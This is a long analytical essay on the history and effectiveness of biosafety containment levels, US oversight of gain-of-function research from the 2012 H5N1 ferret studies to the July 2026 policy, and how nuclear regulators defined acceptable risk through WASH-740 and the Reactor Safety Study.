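In autumn 2001, somebody mailed anthrax spores to two US senators and members of the media. Twenty-two people fell ill and five died. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the part of NIH that funds most work on infections, said the country was short of high-containment space for developing vaccines and treatments. Congress and the administration responded by funding research and construction. GAO put funding for the new biodefence research at $1 billion a year.

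For most of the previous 50 years, the United States had only two BSL-4 sites, the Army's at Fort Detrick in Maryland and CDC's in Atlanta. Three more laboratories opened in the 1990s. Rhodes, GAO's chief technologist, told Congress in 2007 that the total had gone from 5 to 15, but the 15 included laboratories that were still under construction or in planning. In June 2009 GAO found seven in operation, two more than eight years earlier, and expected 13 once all the projects were complete.

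BSL-3 laboratories multiplied much faster. CDC's select agent register listed 415 in 2004 and 1,362 in 2008, with universities accounting for the largest share of the increase. The register has no comparable figures for years before 2004, but a survey of state public health laboratories found 69 at BSL-3 in 2001 and 139 in 2003, so the growth had already begun. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2013) reported 1,495 registered high-containment laboratories in 2010.

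Dangerous work probably grew less than the number of BSL-3 laboratories. Between 2004 and 2008, registered BSL-3 laboratories more than tripled, but the number of people with CDC approval to enter select agent laboratories rose by only 24%, from 8,335 to 10,365. The count of approved people is a rough guide because it includes maintenance staff and people at other biosafety levels. The laboratory count is also imprecise, since a registered "laboratory" could be one room or a whole suite.

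### Nobody had the job of counting

GAO surveyed 12 federal agencies involved with high-containment laboratories and found that none was responsible for tracking all of them or knew how many there were. Laboratories without select agents did not have to register, and those that registered assessed only the risks of their own sites, so nobody was responsible for working out the aggregate risk. Oversight of the registered laboratories also did not grow as fast as their number. Between 2004 and 2008, CDC went from 25 inspectors to 28, while the number of BSL-3 laboratories per inspector rose from 17 to about 49.

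In 2009 GAO recommended that the president's national security adviser name a single body to assess how many laboratories the country needed and their combined risk. The adviser's staff declined, saying this was "not in the best interests of U.S. national security". The White House science office later agreed that the government should periodically review its biodefence research needs, but disputed that the laboratories had multiplied or that the overall risk had risen.

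GAO replied that each additional laboratory adds to the chance of an accident somewhere in the country, which is true as long as the existing ones don't become safer. But GAO also wrote that more laboratories "necessarily" mean more national risk, which is too strong because new facilities might take over work from older, more dangerous ones. If headcount is a fair measure of activity, a 20% fall in risk per worker would have offset the 24% growth in staff.

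There is no good evidence that such a fall took place. Rhodes had told Congress that the risks would be greater at new laboratories, whose staff had less experience, but by 2009 GAO said it was unknown how the risks at new and established laboratories compared. The White House could judge no better, because the government had never counted the laboratories.

### Texas, Atlanta and Pirbright

In February 2006, a researcher at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease that can damage the nervous system, while cleaning a chamber used to spray the germ into the air. She had long experience with tuberculosis but no training in *Brucella*, and she was not authorized to work with it. CDC inspectors visited 13 days later and noticed nothing. Doctors first thought she had flu and took about two months to identify the infection. The university failed to report it, and the case became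 known a year later only because a watchdog group had requested documents under Texas's freedom of information law. CDC suspended all the university's select agent work in June 2007, and the university later paid a $1 million fine.

That same June, lightning struck CDC's campus in Atlanta and cut off both main and backup power to a new BSL-4 building for about an hour. The fans that keep air flowing inward stopped. Construction workers next door had earlier cut a buried grounding cable, and nobody at CDC had noticed. The laboratory had not yet opened, so it contained no live germs. A year later, buildings with BSL-3 laboratories also lost their airflow for about an hour after a bird flew into a transformer and a generator failed.

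Live foot-and-mouth virus escaped from a laboratory site at Pirbright in southern England and caused an outbreak on nearby farms in August 2007. Investigators found cracked, leaking drains at the site. They suspected that contaminated water had leaked into the soil and that vehicles had then carried infected mud off the site. The organizations there had disagreed about who should maintain one of the pipes. Britain already required a licence to work with dangerous animal pathogens, which the United States did not do for high-containment laboratories in general, but licensing had not ensured that the drains were maintained.

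The anthrax letters may have come from a high-containment laboratory. In 2008 the FBI alleged that Bruce Ivins, an Army scientist who had worked at Fort Detrick for 28 years, was the sole culprit. He died before any trial. If the FBI was right, the government responded to a laboratory insider's attack by giving more people the skills and facilities to carry one out. GAO warned about this risk, but also pointed out that Ivins would be one offender in some 60 years, among several thousand people with the same opportunity.

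### The spread abroad

Counts of BSL-4 laboratories worldwide differ so much that comparing them can easily exaggerate growth. The Japan Times (2023) compared 69 laboratories with 25 about a decade earlier, but the 69 included planned sites and those under construction. Medical Brief's *More than 100 labs studying deadly viruses, mapping project finds* gives 51 for 2023, which is probably the fairer comparison and is still about double the earlier count. King's College London's *Boom in labs handling dangerous pathogens not matched by biosafety and biosecurity* (2023) reports that the total including planned sites rose from 59 to 69 in two years. Both of those figures come from the same tracking project, so they are better evidence of recent growth.

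Garbuglia and colleagues, writing in September 2026, cite a count of 110 BSL-4 laboratories in 34 countries, as well as a World Health Organization (WHO) figure of 43. The count of 110 is 41 higher than the 2023 count, but most of that difference presumably reflects different sources and definitions, since the world almost certainly did not build that many in three years. For BSL-3, they give 3,515 laboratories in 149 countries, nearly half of them in the United States.

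Most new BSL-4 construction is in Asia, and about three-quarters of the operating laboratories are in cities, according to King's College London's *Global BioLabs Report 2023*. WHO publishes biosafety guidance, but as *Assessing global pandemic risks from emerging infectious diseases and high containment laboratory* points out, no global body regulates how countries apply it.

Countries have paid the least attention to whether an experiment should take place. Filippa Lentzos, who runs the King's College project with Gregory Koblentz, found that governments were better at preventing accidents than theft and misuse, and weakest on "dual-use" research, whose results could also help someone do harm. Garbuglia and colleagues cite a finding that 92% of countries with a BSL-3 laboratory have no guidelines for the most worrying research of this kind.

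### Did the money or the standards cause the growth?

The standards can't have set off the American boom by themselves. The manual had been in print for 17 years when the anthrax letters arrived, and the country had only five BSL-4 laboratories. According to GAO, the expansion began in the 1990s and accelerated after the attacks, when funding arrived. Elsewhere, disease seems to have mattered more than biodefence. Morse (2025), in *Grand challenge in biosafety and biosecurity*, attributes further growth in high-containment laboratories to outbreaks such as SARS, Ebola and COVID-19, and King's College London found that government public health bodies run over 60% of BSL-4 laboratories.

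The review *The Role of BSL-3 Laboratories in Pandemic Preparedness* attributes America's large number of BSL-3 laboratories to strict federal oversight. But its ranking of countries comes from a search of scientific papers, and it notes that federal grants often require American scientists to publish their methods and safety measures. This requirement would make American laboratories easier to find even if it had no effect on their number.

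The standards did provide a specification. An agency could pay for "a BSL-3 laboratory" and expect a university to know roughly what to build. NIAID funded 13 regional laboratories at BSL-3 and two national ones at BSL-4 on this basis. Rhodes reported that many owners built to BSL-3 while intending to work at BSL-2 for some time, often because they expected to need the higher level later. But the specification was incomplete. The manual is only advisory, no building code deals specifically with high-containment laboratories, and GAO's experts knew of laboratories that had to be altered after construction to comply.

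Whether the levels helped to win over the neighbours is much less clear. GAO mentions controversies over where to put laboratories but doesn't examine how officials resolved them. In 1977, the Cambridge city council used the levels to restrict laboratories as well as to permit them, accepting P3 and banning P4.

High standards also make laboratories expensive. CDC officials told GAO that the enormous cost of a BSL-4 laboratory would deter anyone who didn't need one, and the government expected to spend $1.14 billion on a new animal disease centre in Kansas. The standards have therefore probably kept Ebola out of many ordinary laboratories that might otherwise have studied it. An increase in the number of high-containment laboratories can also reduce risk, as when scientists move an existing project from BSL-2 to BSL-3.

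The containment levels seem to have modestly helped an expansion that fear of attack and disease would have driven anyway. A stronger claim would need evidence that Congress or local residents would have refused the laboratories without the levels, and the GAO reports contain none.

### Have the levels failed?

In 2024, contributors to the online forum LessWrong debated whether biosafety levels had failed, after one of them complained that AI companies were starting to imitate the system. The critic argued that a list of restrictions is a poor way to manage risk when a germ can escape by so many routes. Laboratories trying to follow the rules had suffered serious accidents for decades. If laboratory safety worked as well as aviation safety, the critic added, few people would worry about experiments that make viruses more dangerous.

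David Manheim, who has written extensively on biological risk, replied that the biosafety levels serve their purpose well, and that the weak points are patchy oversight and far too little transparency. He thinks BSL-4 already includes nearly every precaution short of not doing the research. He agreed that there is a problem with lists, but said it lies in the risk groups, which rely on lists of pathogens rather than on actual risks.

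The accident records mostly support Manheim's side of the argument. Garbuglia and colleagues cite a study that found 309 incidents between 2000 and 2021, eight of them fatal, and traced 69% to staff not following procedures. They also list six escapes of the SARS virus from high-containment laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and China. The Singapore laboratory had poorly trained staff, bad records and faulty equipment. Better inspection could have caught much of this without any change to the containment levels. At Texas A&M, too, the rules already required the training that the researcher never received, and the university kept quiet about the result.

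The power failure in Atlanta fits the critic's case better. Standard procedures did not require anyone to monitor the grounding cable, so CDC could have followed them and still lost its airflow. Afterwards, CDC added a yearly test of the cable to its list of checks. Pirbright supports both sides, because the leaking drains were both an overlooked escape route and a maintenance failure that an inspector could have found.

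Risk Group 4 germs were involved in about 7% of the escapes in the study, compared with 75% for Group 3. The difference could reflect effective BSL-4 containment, or far fewer people handling Group 4 germs. GAO judged the overall safety record of high-containment laboratories to be good. Even so, an accident with a germ that is rarely fatal can do great damage. Garbuglia and colleagues link a 2019 *Brucella* outbreak in Lanzhou, China, to expired disinfectants. The local health commission had recorded 10,528 cases by November 2020.

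None of these figures is an accident rate. To compare laboratories with airlines, or BSL-3 with BSL-4, researchers would need to know how many hours people work at each level and how often something goes wrong. Many countries don't require laboratories to report accidents, and the experts GAO consulted thought it highly probable that many incidents go unrecorded because nobody was seriously hurt. They also said that some form of anonymity, as in aviation's system for reporting mistakes, would encourage staff to report incidents.

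## Case-by-case review of gain-of-function research

Biosafety levels govern how scientists carry out an experiment. The US government has also tried to decide whether one small class of experiments, those that could create a germ capable of starting a pandemic, should be done at all. Since 2013 it has reviewed some of them individually, frozen funding twice and, in July 2026, banned federal support for those it considers most dangerous.

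### Which experiments are in dispute

"Gain of function" is too broad a name for this class. Epstein explains in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (2025) that biologists use the phrase for any mutation that gives an organism a new or stronger property, including many unrelated to pandemics.

White House guidance from 2017 defined the disputed class more precisely. A potential pandemic pathogen is "likely highly transmissible" and able to spread uncontrollably among people, and "likely highly virulent", causing significant illness or death. An enhanced potential pandemic pathogen is one that results from making a pathogen more transmissible or more virulent. Because the definition depends only on the end product, it can cover research that starts with an animal virus that doesn't infect people. A virus collected from nature never counts as enhanced,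 however deadly it is. The guidance also exempted disease surveillance and vaccine development.

Reviewers have to apply such a definition before the experiment, when nobody knows for certain what it will produce. Some researchers therefore objected to rules about what an experiment is "reasonably anticipated" to create. Epstein replies that the alternative makes no sense, because scientists would have to finish an experiment to learn whether they should have started it.

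The best-known borderline case is an NIH grant that paid for work at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Researchers there built hybrid coronaviruses by combining one bat virus with the spike proteins of others, and tested them in mice engineered to carry the human version of the viruses' receptor. NIH decided that neither the 2014 funding pause nor the 2017 rules applied, but it required the researchers to stop work and notify the agency if a hybrid grew to more than ten times the concentration of the original virus. At a Senate hearing in July 2021, Senator Rand Paul insisted that NIH had funded gain-of-function research in Wuhan, and Anthony Fauci, the head of NIAID, denied it. Paul used the term for research that made a virus more harmful, while Fauci used it for research that required special review. NIH says the viruses in this project were too genetically different from the one that causes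 Covid to have produced it.

A similar problem arose in 2022 over a Covid virus altered at Boston University. Genetic Literacy Project's *COVID research transparency* (2022) reports that NIH rebuked the university for not seeking permission, although the altered strain was less lethal than the original in mice. Whether scientists have "enhanced" a virus depends on which strain they compare it with. It was also doubtful that any Covid virus, even the one that caused the pandemic, met the 2017 definition, because Covid spreads very easily but kills only a small share of the people it infects (Zimmer and Mueller, 2022).

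### Bird flu in ferrets

In late 2011, US officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel that could only advise the government, to review two unpublished papers on H5N1 bird flu. The virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. Two teams, one of them led by the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier, had altered it so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as a stand-in for humans. The board first recommended leaving out details that might help someone misuse the work, then reversed itself in March 2012 and supported full publication, unanimously for one paper and by 12 votes to 6 for the other.

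By then the leaders of the two teams and 37 colleagues had announced a 60-day pause on experiments that would make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals. The pause lasted a year and, like the 1974 halt on recombinant DNA, was voluntary and ended when rules were forthcoming. NIH discussed draft rules with flu researchers in December 2012, the researchers declared the pause over in January, and NIH's parent department, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), issued the rules in February.

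HHS now had to approve any research proposed for its funding that was likely to make H5N1 spread through the air between mammals, and it later extended the rule to H7N9, another bird flu. A proposal had to meet seven criteria. The first, which Epstein considers the most important and calls the "No Blue Sky" principle, was that the virus could evolve naturally. If a germ will never arise in nature, studying it protects nobody, and it could start a pandemic only by escaping from the laboratory. Epstein mentions no proposal that HHS refused under these rules.

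### The funding pause of 2014

In 2014, federal laboratories reported that they had shipped live anthrax instead of killed samples, found smallpox vials that should have been removed or destroyed decades earlier, and contaminated a mild flu virus with H5N1. None of these incidents involved enhanced pathogens, but they happened at laboratories that should have had the best safety procedures in the country. Scientists split into two camps. The Cambridge Working Group wanted to curtail the creation of potential pandemic pathogens until there was a credible assessment of the risks. Scientists for Science, which included the leaders of both ferret studies, replied that such research was essential and could be done safely.

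In October 2014 the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air, in mammals. The head of a funding agency could grant an exception for work that was "urgently necessary" for public health or national security. The White House also asked researchers with existing or private funding to stop voluntarily. About 18 NIH projects possibly fell under the pause, according to *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2014).

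### Two estimates of the risk

Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist, and Thomas Inglesby, a specialist in health security, supported the pause. They roughly estimated the expected deaths from work with enhanced flu viruses by multiplying the chance that a laboratory worker catches the virus, the chance that the infection spreads worldwide, and the number of people a pandemic would kill. They based the chance of a laboratory infection on reports of infections at American laboratories handling select agents and on NIAID's records of its own BSL-3 laboratories.

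| Step | Per laboratory per year | Per full-time worker per year |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an infection | 0.2% (4 infections in about 2,044 laboratory-years) | 1% (3 infections in 634,500 hours of work) |
| Chance that it spreads worldwide | 5–60% | 5–60% |
| Chance of causing a pandemic | 0.01–0.1% | 0.05–0.6% |
| Expected deaths | 2,000–1.4 million | 10,000 to over 10 million |

They estimated the death toll by assuming that a pandemic would infect 24–38% of about 7 billion people and kill between 1% and 60% of those infected. They reported a range of 2 million to 1.4 billion deaths. The lower number looks like a mistake, since their inputs give about 17 million, which also fits their final estimate of 2,000 expected deaths per laboratory-year.

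Lipsitch and Inglesby listed reasons why their estimate might be too high. Most of this work takes place in laboratories with more protection than ordinary BSL-3, staff can receive vaccines and antiviral drugs, and a virus that spreads among ferrets may not spread among people. The estimate might also be too low, because countries with weaker standards could take up the work and because they had divided the BSL-3 infections by a total that included laboratories at other levels.

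Fouchier replied in the same journal in 2015, calculating that research like his would cause a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years. Lipsitch and Inglesby's range works out to once in 1,000 to 10,000 years for each laboratory, so the estimates differ by a factor of at least three million. Even if a pandemic killed 1.4 billion people, Fouchier's rate would imply about one expected death every 24 years.

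Most of the gap comes from how much each side credited precautions. Lipsitch and Inglesby started from the average record of American laboratories and treated the extra safeguards as a reason to adjust the result. Fouchier started from the conditions in his own laboratory, which had sealed cabinets, respirators, vaccinated staff and plans for isolating anyone exposed, and multiplied together the reductions in risk he expected from these precautions.

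That multiplication is valid only if the precautions fail independently. If they do, three safeguards that each fail once in 100 times will all fail together once in a million times. But if a careless worker or a bad manager defeats all three at once in one case out of 1,000, the true figure is about one in 1,000. In the Texas A&M brucellosis case, training, diagnosis and reporting all failed together. Fouchier's laboratory may well have been much safer than average, but no laboratory has a long enough record to support a figure in the billions of years. Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate is crude too, since it rests on a handful of infections and a fatality rate that could be anywhere from 1% to 60%, but it is much more likely to be wrong by a factor of 100 than by a factor of three million.

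### Four reviews in seven years

The NSABB recommended a new system in May 2016, and the White House issued it as guidance in January 2017 under the name Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight, or P3CO. The pause would end for each department once it set up its own review. HHS did so in December 2017. No other department followed, so in principle the pause continued for the rest.

A proposal first had to pass ordinary scientific review. If the funding agency, in practice NIH, then judged the work likely to create or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen, it sent the proposal to a review group at HHS. The group considered eight criteria, including whether a safer method could answer the same question, whether the benefits justified the risks, and whether the pathogen was a credible source of a future pandemic. None of the criteria set a numerical limit on risk. HHS could bar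 funding, but its approval did not oblige the agency to fund the work.

HHS reviewed four proposals in about seven years. It approved two projects that had been waiting since the 2014 pause, after changes meant to increase their benefits and reduce their risks. For a third, submitted in 2019, it allowed funding only for the parts that did not involve enhanced pathogens. It refused the fourth, submitted in 2024.

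People who had helped write the policy were surprised that the number was so low. Epstein compares that number with a survey of biosafety professionals on whether their institutions did research that might generate enhanced potential pandemic pathogens. Of the 361 who answered, 63 said yes. Some may have worked at the same institution, but the answers still suggest that dozens of institutions did such research. Either many of these professionals misunderstood the definition or most of the work never reached the reviewers, and Epstein finds neither explanation reassuring.

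The White House published the next policy in May 2024, aiming to cover more of this research. It included pathogens that cause "moderate to severe" disease, which removed the doubt about Covid, and it ended the exemptions for surveillance and vaccine work. Federal agencies would still refer proposals to reviewers in their own departments, who could refuse them. University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) notes that the rules were still narrower than an earlier proposal. Lipsitch gave them an A minus, according to Zimmer and Mueller (2024), but was disappointed that the public would not learn more about the experiments.

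The new policy also dropped the No Blue Sky principle, for reasons Epstein finds hard to explain. Without it, scientists could argue that knowledge from a purely speculative germ might someday prevent a pandemic, and that this possible benefit justified the risk of causing one now. Reviewers had almost no time to refuse any research under the policy. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, and President Trump signed an executive order calling for a different one the day before.

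### From review to prohibition

The May 2025 order directed federal agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research". According to NIH instructions that the University of Maine passed on to its researchers, NIH would end support for such work in "countries of concern" and in countries without adequate oversight, and suspend it elsewhere until a new policy was ready. NIH suspended 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (虎嗅网, 2026), an article on a Chinese news site. By September 2025 the deadlines for the new policy had passed without one, and Reason (2025) reported signs that NIH was still funding risky work on viruses.

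The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, which finally appeared in July 2026, lists seven outcomes, among them making a germ more harmful or transmissible, helping it resist drugs or vaccines, widening the range of species it can infect, and bringing back an extinct germ. An experiment counts as dangerous gain-of-function research if it aims at, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving one of these outcomes, and could also cause "significant negative societal consequences". Federal agencies may not fund such an experiment. If an experiment only has the potential for such an outcome, an agency may fund it after a new independent body has reviewed it and recommended that it go ahead.

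Under P3CO, HHS reviewers asked whether a dangerous experiment was worth doing. The new reviewers are therefore supposed to do a different job, which is to confirm that an experiment doesn't belong to the banned class. Under a footnote, however, they are also supposed to weigh the possible benefits of research that contributes to medical countermeasures, such as vaccines, against the possible harm. Reviewers could approve a good deal of research by reading that footnote generously, or stop much of ordinary microbiology by reading the seven outcomes strictly. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* reports that Lipsitch, who has campaigned for tighter rules for years, said the policy could turn out too permissive or too restrictive.

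The policy addresses the problem of work that never reaches review. Scientists must state in writing whether their proposals fall into either class, and the review body may check up to a quarter of the statements in which scientists answer no. A scientist or university that breaks the rules can lose current funding and become ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years.

NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice to researchers, said that the suspended projects would stay paused until the review body existed and agencies had issued their guidance. The review body was due by 18 October and the guidance by 17 November, although another passage in the policy allows 180 days for guidance, which would run into January 2027. As of early December 2026, NIH does not appear to have published its guidance, nor the review body any decision. The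 government has banned a class of research and frozen 40 projects that may belong to it, but has not yet told the scientists which of them do.

### Did review provide cover?

The best evidence that review legitimized dangerous work is the way the 2014 pause ended. The White House had said from the start that the pause would last until the government adopted a new policy. Once HHS had its review process, it approved both of the paused projects it reviewed. *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation* criticizes HHS for doing this without notifying the public or explaining how it reached its decision. The approvals became public in January 2019. The pause stayed in force in other departments, which never set up a review, though there is no sign that any of them wanted to fund such work.

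Review may also have helped legitimize experiments that never went through it. Fauci's answer to Senator Paul relied on NIH's decision that the Wuhan grant did not need P3CO review. Because dangerous experiments had a special procedure, officials could treat experiments outside it as safe, even though the agency that funded the research also decided which experiments reviewers saw.

But the work probably would not have been banned otherwise. In 2014 even the critics were asking for a pause and a proper risk assessment. Scientific American published a piece at the time complaining that an earlier debate had stalled while the research "steamed ahead", which suggests that there would have been more of it without any rules. P3CO was therefore more permissive than an indefinite pause but more restrictive than the situation before 2012. It allowed very little documented growth. How much two projects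 matter depends on whether the risk was as high as Lipsitch and Inglesby argued or as low as Fouchier argued.

### Did it chill useful work?

The 2025 suspensions are the best evidence for critics of the restrictions. About half of the suspended projects involved tuberculosis, which is unlikely to cause a sudden pandemic because it spreads slowly and is treatable. 虎嗅网 reports that NIH also stopped some antibody research with no direct connection to a pathogen. It quotes Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins, who thinks the 2026 policy is meant to discourage all research into infectious disease. The American Society for Microbiology said that shutting down such broad categories of research would weaken the country's response to future outbreaks, as CIDRAP reported in *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

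Virologists had made a similar complaint about the 2014 pause. *Zika Virus Focuses the Gain-of-Function Debate*, a 2016 commentary, warned that the longer the pause lasted, the more likely it was that important work would never happen or would move elsewhere. The two projects that HHS eventually approved had waited more than three years.

These complaints, however, are about freezes and broad prohibitions. Under case-by-case review, one proposal and part of another were refused. The prospect of review could also have discouraged scientists from applying, but this would be hard to detect because laboratories leave no record when they choose a different experiment. The low number of reviews is therefore weak evidence for either side, since critics can attribute it to dangerous work escaping review and virologists to useful work being deterred. The survey supports the critics, if respondents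 understood the question.

The value of the lost work is also uncertain. Supporters of the ferret experiments say the work proved that a few mutations could make H5N1 spread between mammals, which nobody could have shown for certain any other way. They also hoped that health officials could watch for the same mutations in wild birds. Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that a mutation's effect depends on the rest of the virus. One mutation that had appeared repeatedly in such experiments caused alarm when it turned up in the 2009 flu pandemic, but it did not make that virus more dangerous or more contagious. Lipsitch and Inglesby also saw no sign that the experiments had changed how governments prepared for H5N1, and argued that the same money could pay for safer flu research. On this view, the loss from pausing these experiments is only the difference between their benefits and those of the research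 that replaces them.

This reply doesn't help the tuberculosis researchers, whose work Lipsitch and Inglesby never proposed to stop. Lipsitch and Inglesby had described the experiments that worried them as a tiny portion of infectious disease research. The 2026 ban applies only to federally funded research, so it doesn't cover every experiment of the kind they did want to stop. According to the policy, Congress would have to act before the government could stop the rest.

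## Acceptable risk and the licensing of nuclear power plants

The officials who reviewed gain-of-function proposals never had a numerical limit for how much risk was too much. US nuclear regulators spent more than 30 years looking for one. An acceptable risk is a level of risk that a regulator declares low enough for an activity to go ahead. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which opened nuclear power to private companies, required "adequate protection" of the public but didn't define it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) recounts in *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025) that Congress left the definition to the NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC).

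### How safe is safe enough?

One approach is to compare a new risk with risks that people already bear. In 1969 Chauncey Starr, dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, used records of accidents and disease to estimate how much danger people had put up with in return for the benefits of various technologies. By this measure nuclear power was safer than almost anything else. Wellock (2021) reports in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* that Starr blamed over-cautious experts for a generation of "nuclear hypochondriacs" and expected such comparisons to win the public over.

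The usual objection to comparing reactors with driving or skiing is that drivers and skiers choose their risks, while a reactor's neighbours may have had no say. Starr allowed for this, estimating that people accept about 1,000 times more risk from activities they choose than from those imposed on them. But people can also put up with a risk without agreeing to it, as they did for generations when they breathed coal smoke because they had little alternative.

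A regulator can instead set a numerical target. In 1967 the British nuclear expert F. R. Farmer drew a curve that set lower permissible frequencies for larger releases of radioactive iodine. AEC staff later adopted an informal target of one major accident per million years of reactor operation, and one per ten million years for any single cause.

Nobody can check such a target against experience. If the true chance of an accident were one in 10 million per reactor per year, 1,000 reactors would have one every 10,000 years on average. Regulators therefore have to rely on calculations, which can differ widely. General Electric put the chance that a reactor would fail to shut down after a routine fault at less than one in 400 trillion. Other experts in the United States, Canada and Britain put it between one in 100 and one in 10,000. The AEC adviser Stephen Hanauer called General Electric's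 figure "nonsense". In a later example from the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the industry, analysts first calculated that one of two Tennessee plants with the same design and owner was about 13 times more likely than the other to have an accident, then revised this to twice as likely.

The third approach is to make the risk "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), which means reducing it until any further reduction would cost more than it is worth. This requires putting a price on safety. In 1983 the NRC chose $1,000 per person-rem avoided for a trial period. A rem is a unit of radiation dose, and one person-rem is one rem to one person or a tenth of a rem to each of ten people. The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade group, had proposed $100, which it said was equivalent to $1 million per life saved. By the same conversion, the NRC's figure was equivalent to $10 million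 per life saved.

Suppose a repair costs $1 million and spares the public 2,000 person-rem. The benefit is worth $2 million at the NRC's price of $1,000 per person-rem but only $200,000 at the industry's price of $100, so the repair is justified only at the NRC's price. Engineers can estimate the dose, but somebody has to choose the price, and the company paying for the repair will probably want a lower one than the people living near the plant.

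### Promoter and regulator

The 1954 Act told the AEC both to encourage a private nuclear industry and to keep it safe. There was too little operating experience to estimate the chance of an accident, so the AEC asked each applicant to design for the "maximum credible accident", the worst accident that experts found believable. This was typically a break in a large pipe carrying cooling water. The applicant had to show that the containment building, a nearly leaktight shell around the reactor, would hold the radioactivity in.

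Siting rules issued in 1962 required distance as a further safeguard. The applicant had to calculate the dose that someone standing at the site boundary would receive in the two hours after the accident began. That dose could not exceed 25 rem to the whole body or 300 rem to the thyroid.

Under these rules, a company that built a strong enough containment on a large enough site could expect a licence. The thick walls and some distance from the reactor gave the public real protection. But the review excluded any accident that the experts judged not credible, however bad it might be. In the early 1970s the AEC still left the worst class of accidents out of its environmental impact statements because it estimated their probability at one in 100 million.

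The AEC's double role probably made it more lenient. Hamblin (2023), reviewing Wellock's book *Safe Enough?*, writes that the agency did little to impose safety standards and often bowed to industry preferences. Hamblin adds that few people in the 1950s and 1960s wanted to hamper nuclear power, so an agency without a duty to promote it might have been lenient too.

### A worst case and a cap on liability

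An accident could still bankrupt utilities and manufacturers. While Congress considered a bill to protect them, its Joint Committee on Atomic Energy asked how bad an accident could be. The AEC answered in 1957 with *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, known as WASH-740. The report's official abstract gives the assumed reactor's output as 500 megawatts of heat, about a sixth that of a typical 1970s plant. If the reactor lost its cooling water, and both the emergency cooling and the containment failed, the accident could kill 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and cause $7 billion of property damage. The AEC polled experts and put the chance at around one in a million per reactor per year, but admitted that nobody would ever know it exactly.

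Congress passed the Price–Anderson Act in September 1957. It capped total liability for a single accident at $560 million, with $60 million to come from private insurers and the rest from the government. The cap was 8% of the damage estimated in WASH-740's worst case.

Manufacturers had told Congress that they would not risk their companies without such protection, so the Act is the clearest case of a rule that enabled the industry to grow. It also gave victims a guaranteed fund to draw on instead of having to sue a bankrupt utility. In the worst case, however, the fund would have covered only 8% of the damage, and victims would have had to bear the rest themselves or persuade Congress to pay more. In principle, a cap on damages also gives a company less reason to be careful, though Starr later argued that the desire to protect an expensive plant would often lead companies to make it safer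 than the public demanded.

WASH-740 badly damaged the AEC's efforts to reassure people. Time judged that its example had probably "caused more disaffection with nuclear power plants than any other argument". In 1964 the Joint Committee asked for an update, and the results were worse because reactors had become larger. The Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)* gives the new figures as 45,000 deaths, 100,000 injuries and $17 billion of damage.

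The AEC tried to soften these figures by adding probabilities. One contractor, working from the short operating record, could say only that a major accident was no more likely than once in 500 years of reactor operation, which meant that a fleet of 1,000 reactors could have as many as two a year. A second estimate put the probability between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion, and the AEC's regulatory staff considered it useless.

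The AEC did not publish the update, and it turned down requests for it from opponents of nuclear power and from Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska. The figures would have embarrassed any regulator, but the AEC also had to promote reactors, which gave it a stronger reason to withhold them. People deciding whether to accept a nearby plant could see the 1957 estimate, but not the worse one for the larger reactors that utilities now wanted to build.

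### Orders rise as the safety case changes

Utilities ordered about 50 reactors in 1966 and 1967, just as the main argument for their safety became untenable. Experts reviewing two large reactors in 1966 realized that a molten core might burn through the reactor vessel and breach the containment. They called this the "China syndrome", after a joke about how far down the core would go. Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, recalled that nuclear experts had counted on the containment to hold in every accident. Now they had to argue that a severe accident was possible but extremely unlikely.

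General Electric proposed relying on highly dependable emergency cooling in exchange for looser containment requirements. The AEC refused this trade. But an AEC task force agreed that good enough emergency cooling would make a meltdown not credible, and the agency moved research money from the study of molten cores to cooling tests. A 1965 draft of the AEC's design criteria had required the containment to survive a complete failure of emergency cooling. The 1967 draft required only a "substantial margin", although it also had 70 criteria, up from about two dozen, and required many more backup systems.

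The AEC continued to license plants while its case depended on probabilities it could not yet calculate. Utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 alone, and by the end of 1974 they had ordered more than 200, although they later cancelled many of them. The licensing rules were not the only cause of this growth. Demand for electricity was rising quickly, and manufacturers had won early customers by offering complete plants at fixed prices.

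### How the Reactor Safety Study worked

By 1972 the AEC had lost an important environmental case in court, and critics at its hearings on emergency cooling had accused it of silencing a dissenter on its staff. It hired Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, to lead a new study of accident risk, known as WASH-1400. The AEC's general manager hoped the study would bury WASH-740. According to the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), the work took 60 people three years and cost about $4 million.

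The method, probabilistic risk assessment, breaks an accident that has never happened into failures common enough to measure. Analysts begin with an event tree, which starts with an event such as a broken pipe and branches according to whether each safety system in turn works or fails. This simplified example uses invented numbers and follows only the worst branch.

| Step | Chance at this step | Chance of getting this far in a year |
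|---|---|---|
| A large cooling pipe breaks | 1 in 1,000 per year | 1 in 1,000 |
| Emergency cooling fails, and the core melts | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| The containment fails early, and radioactivity escapes | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million |

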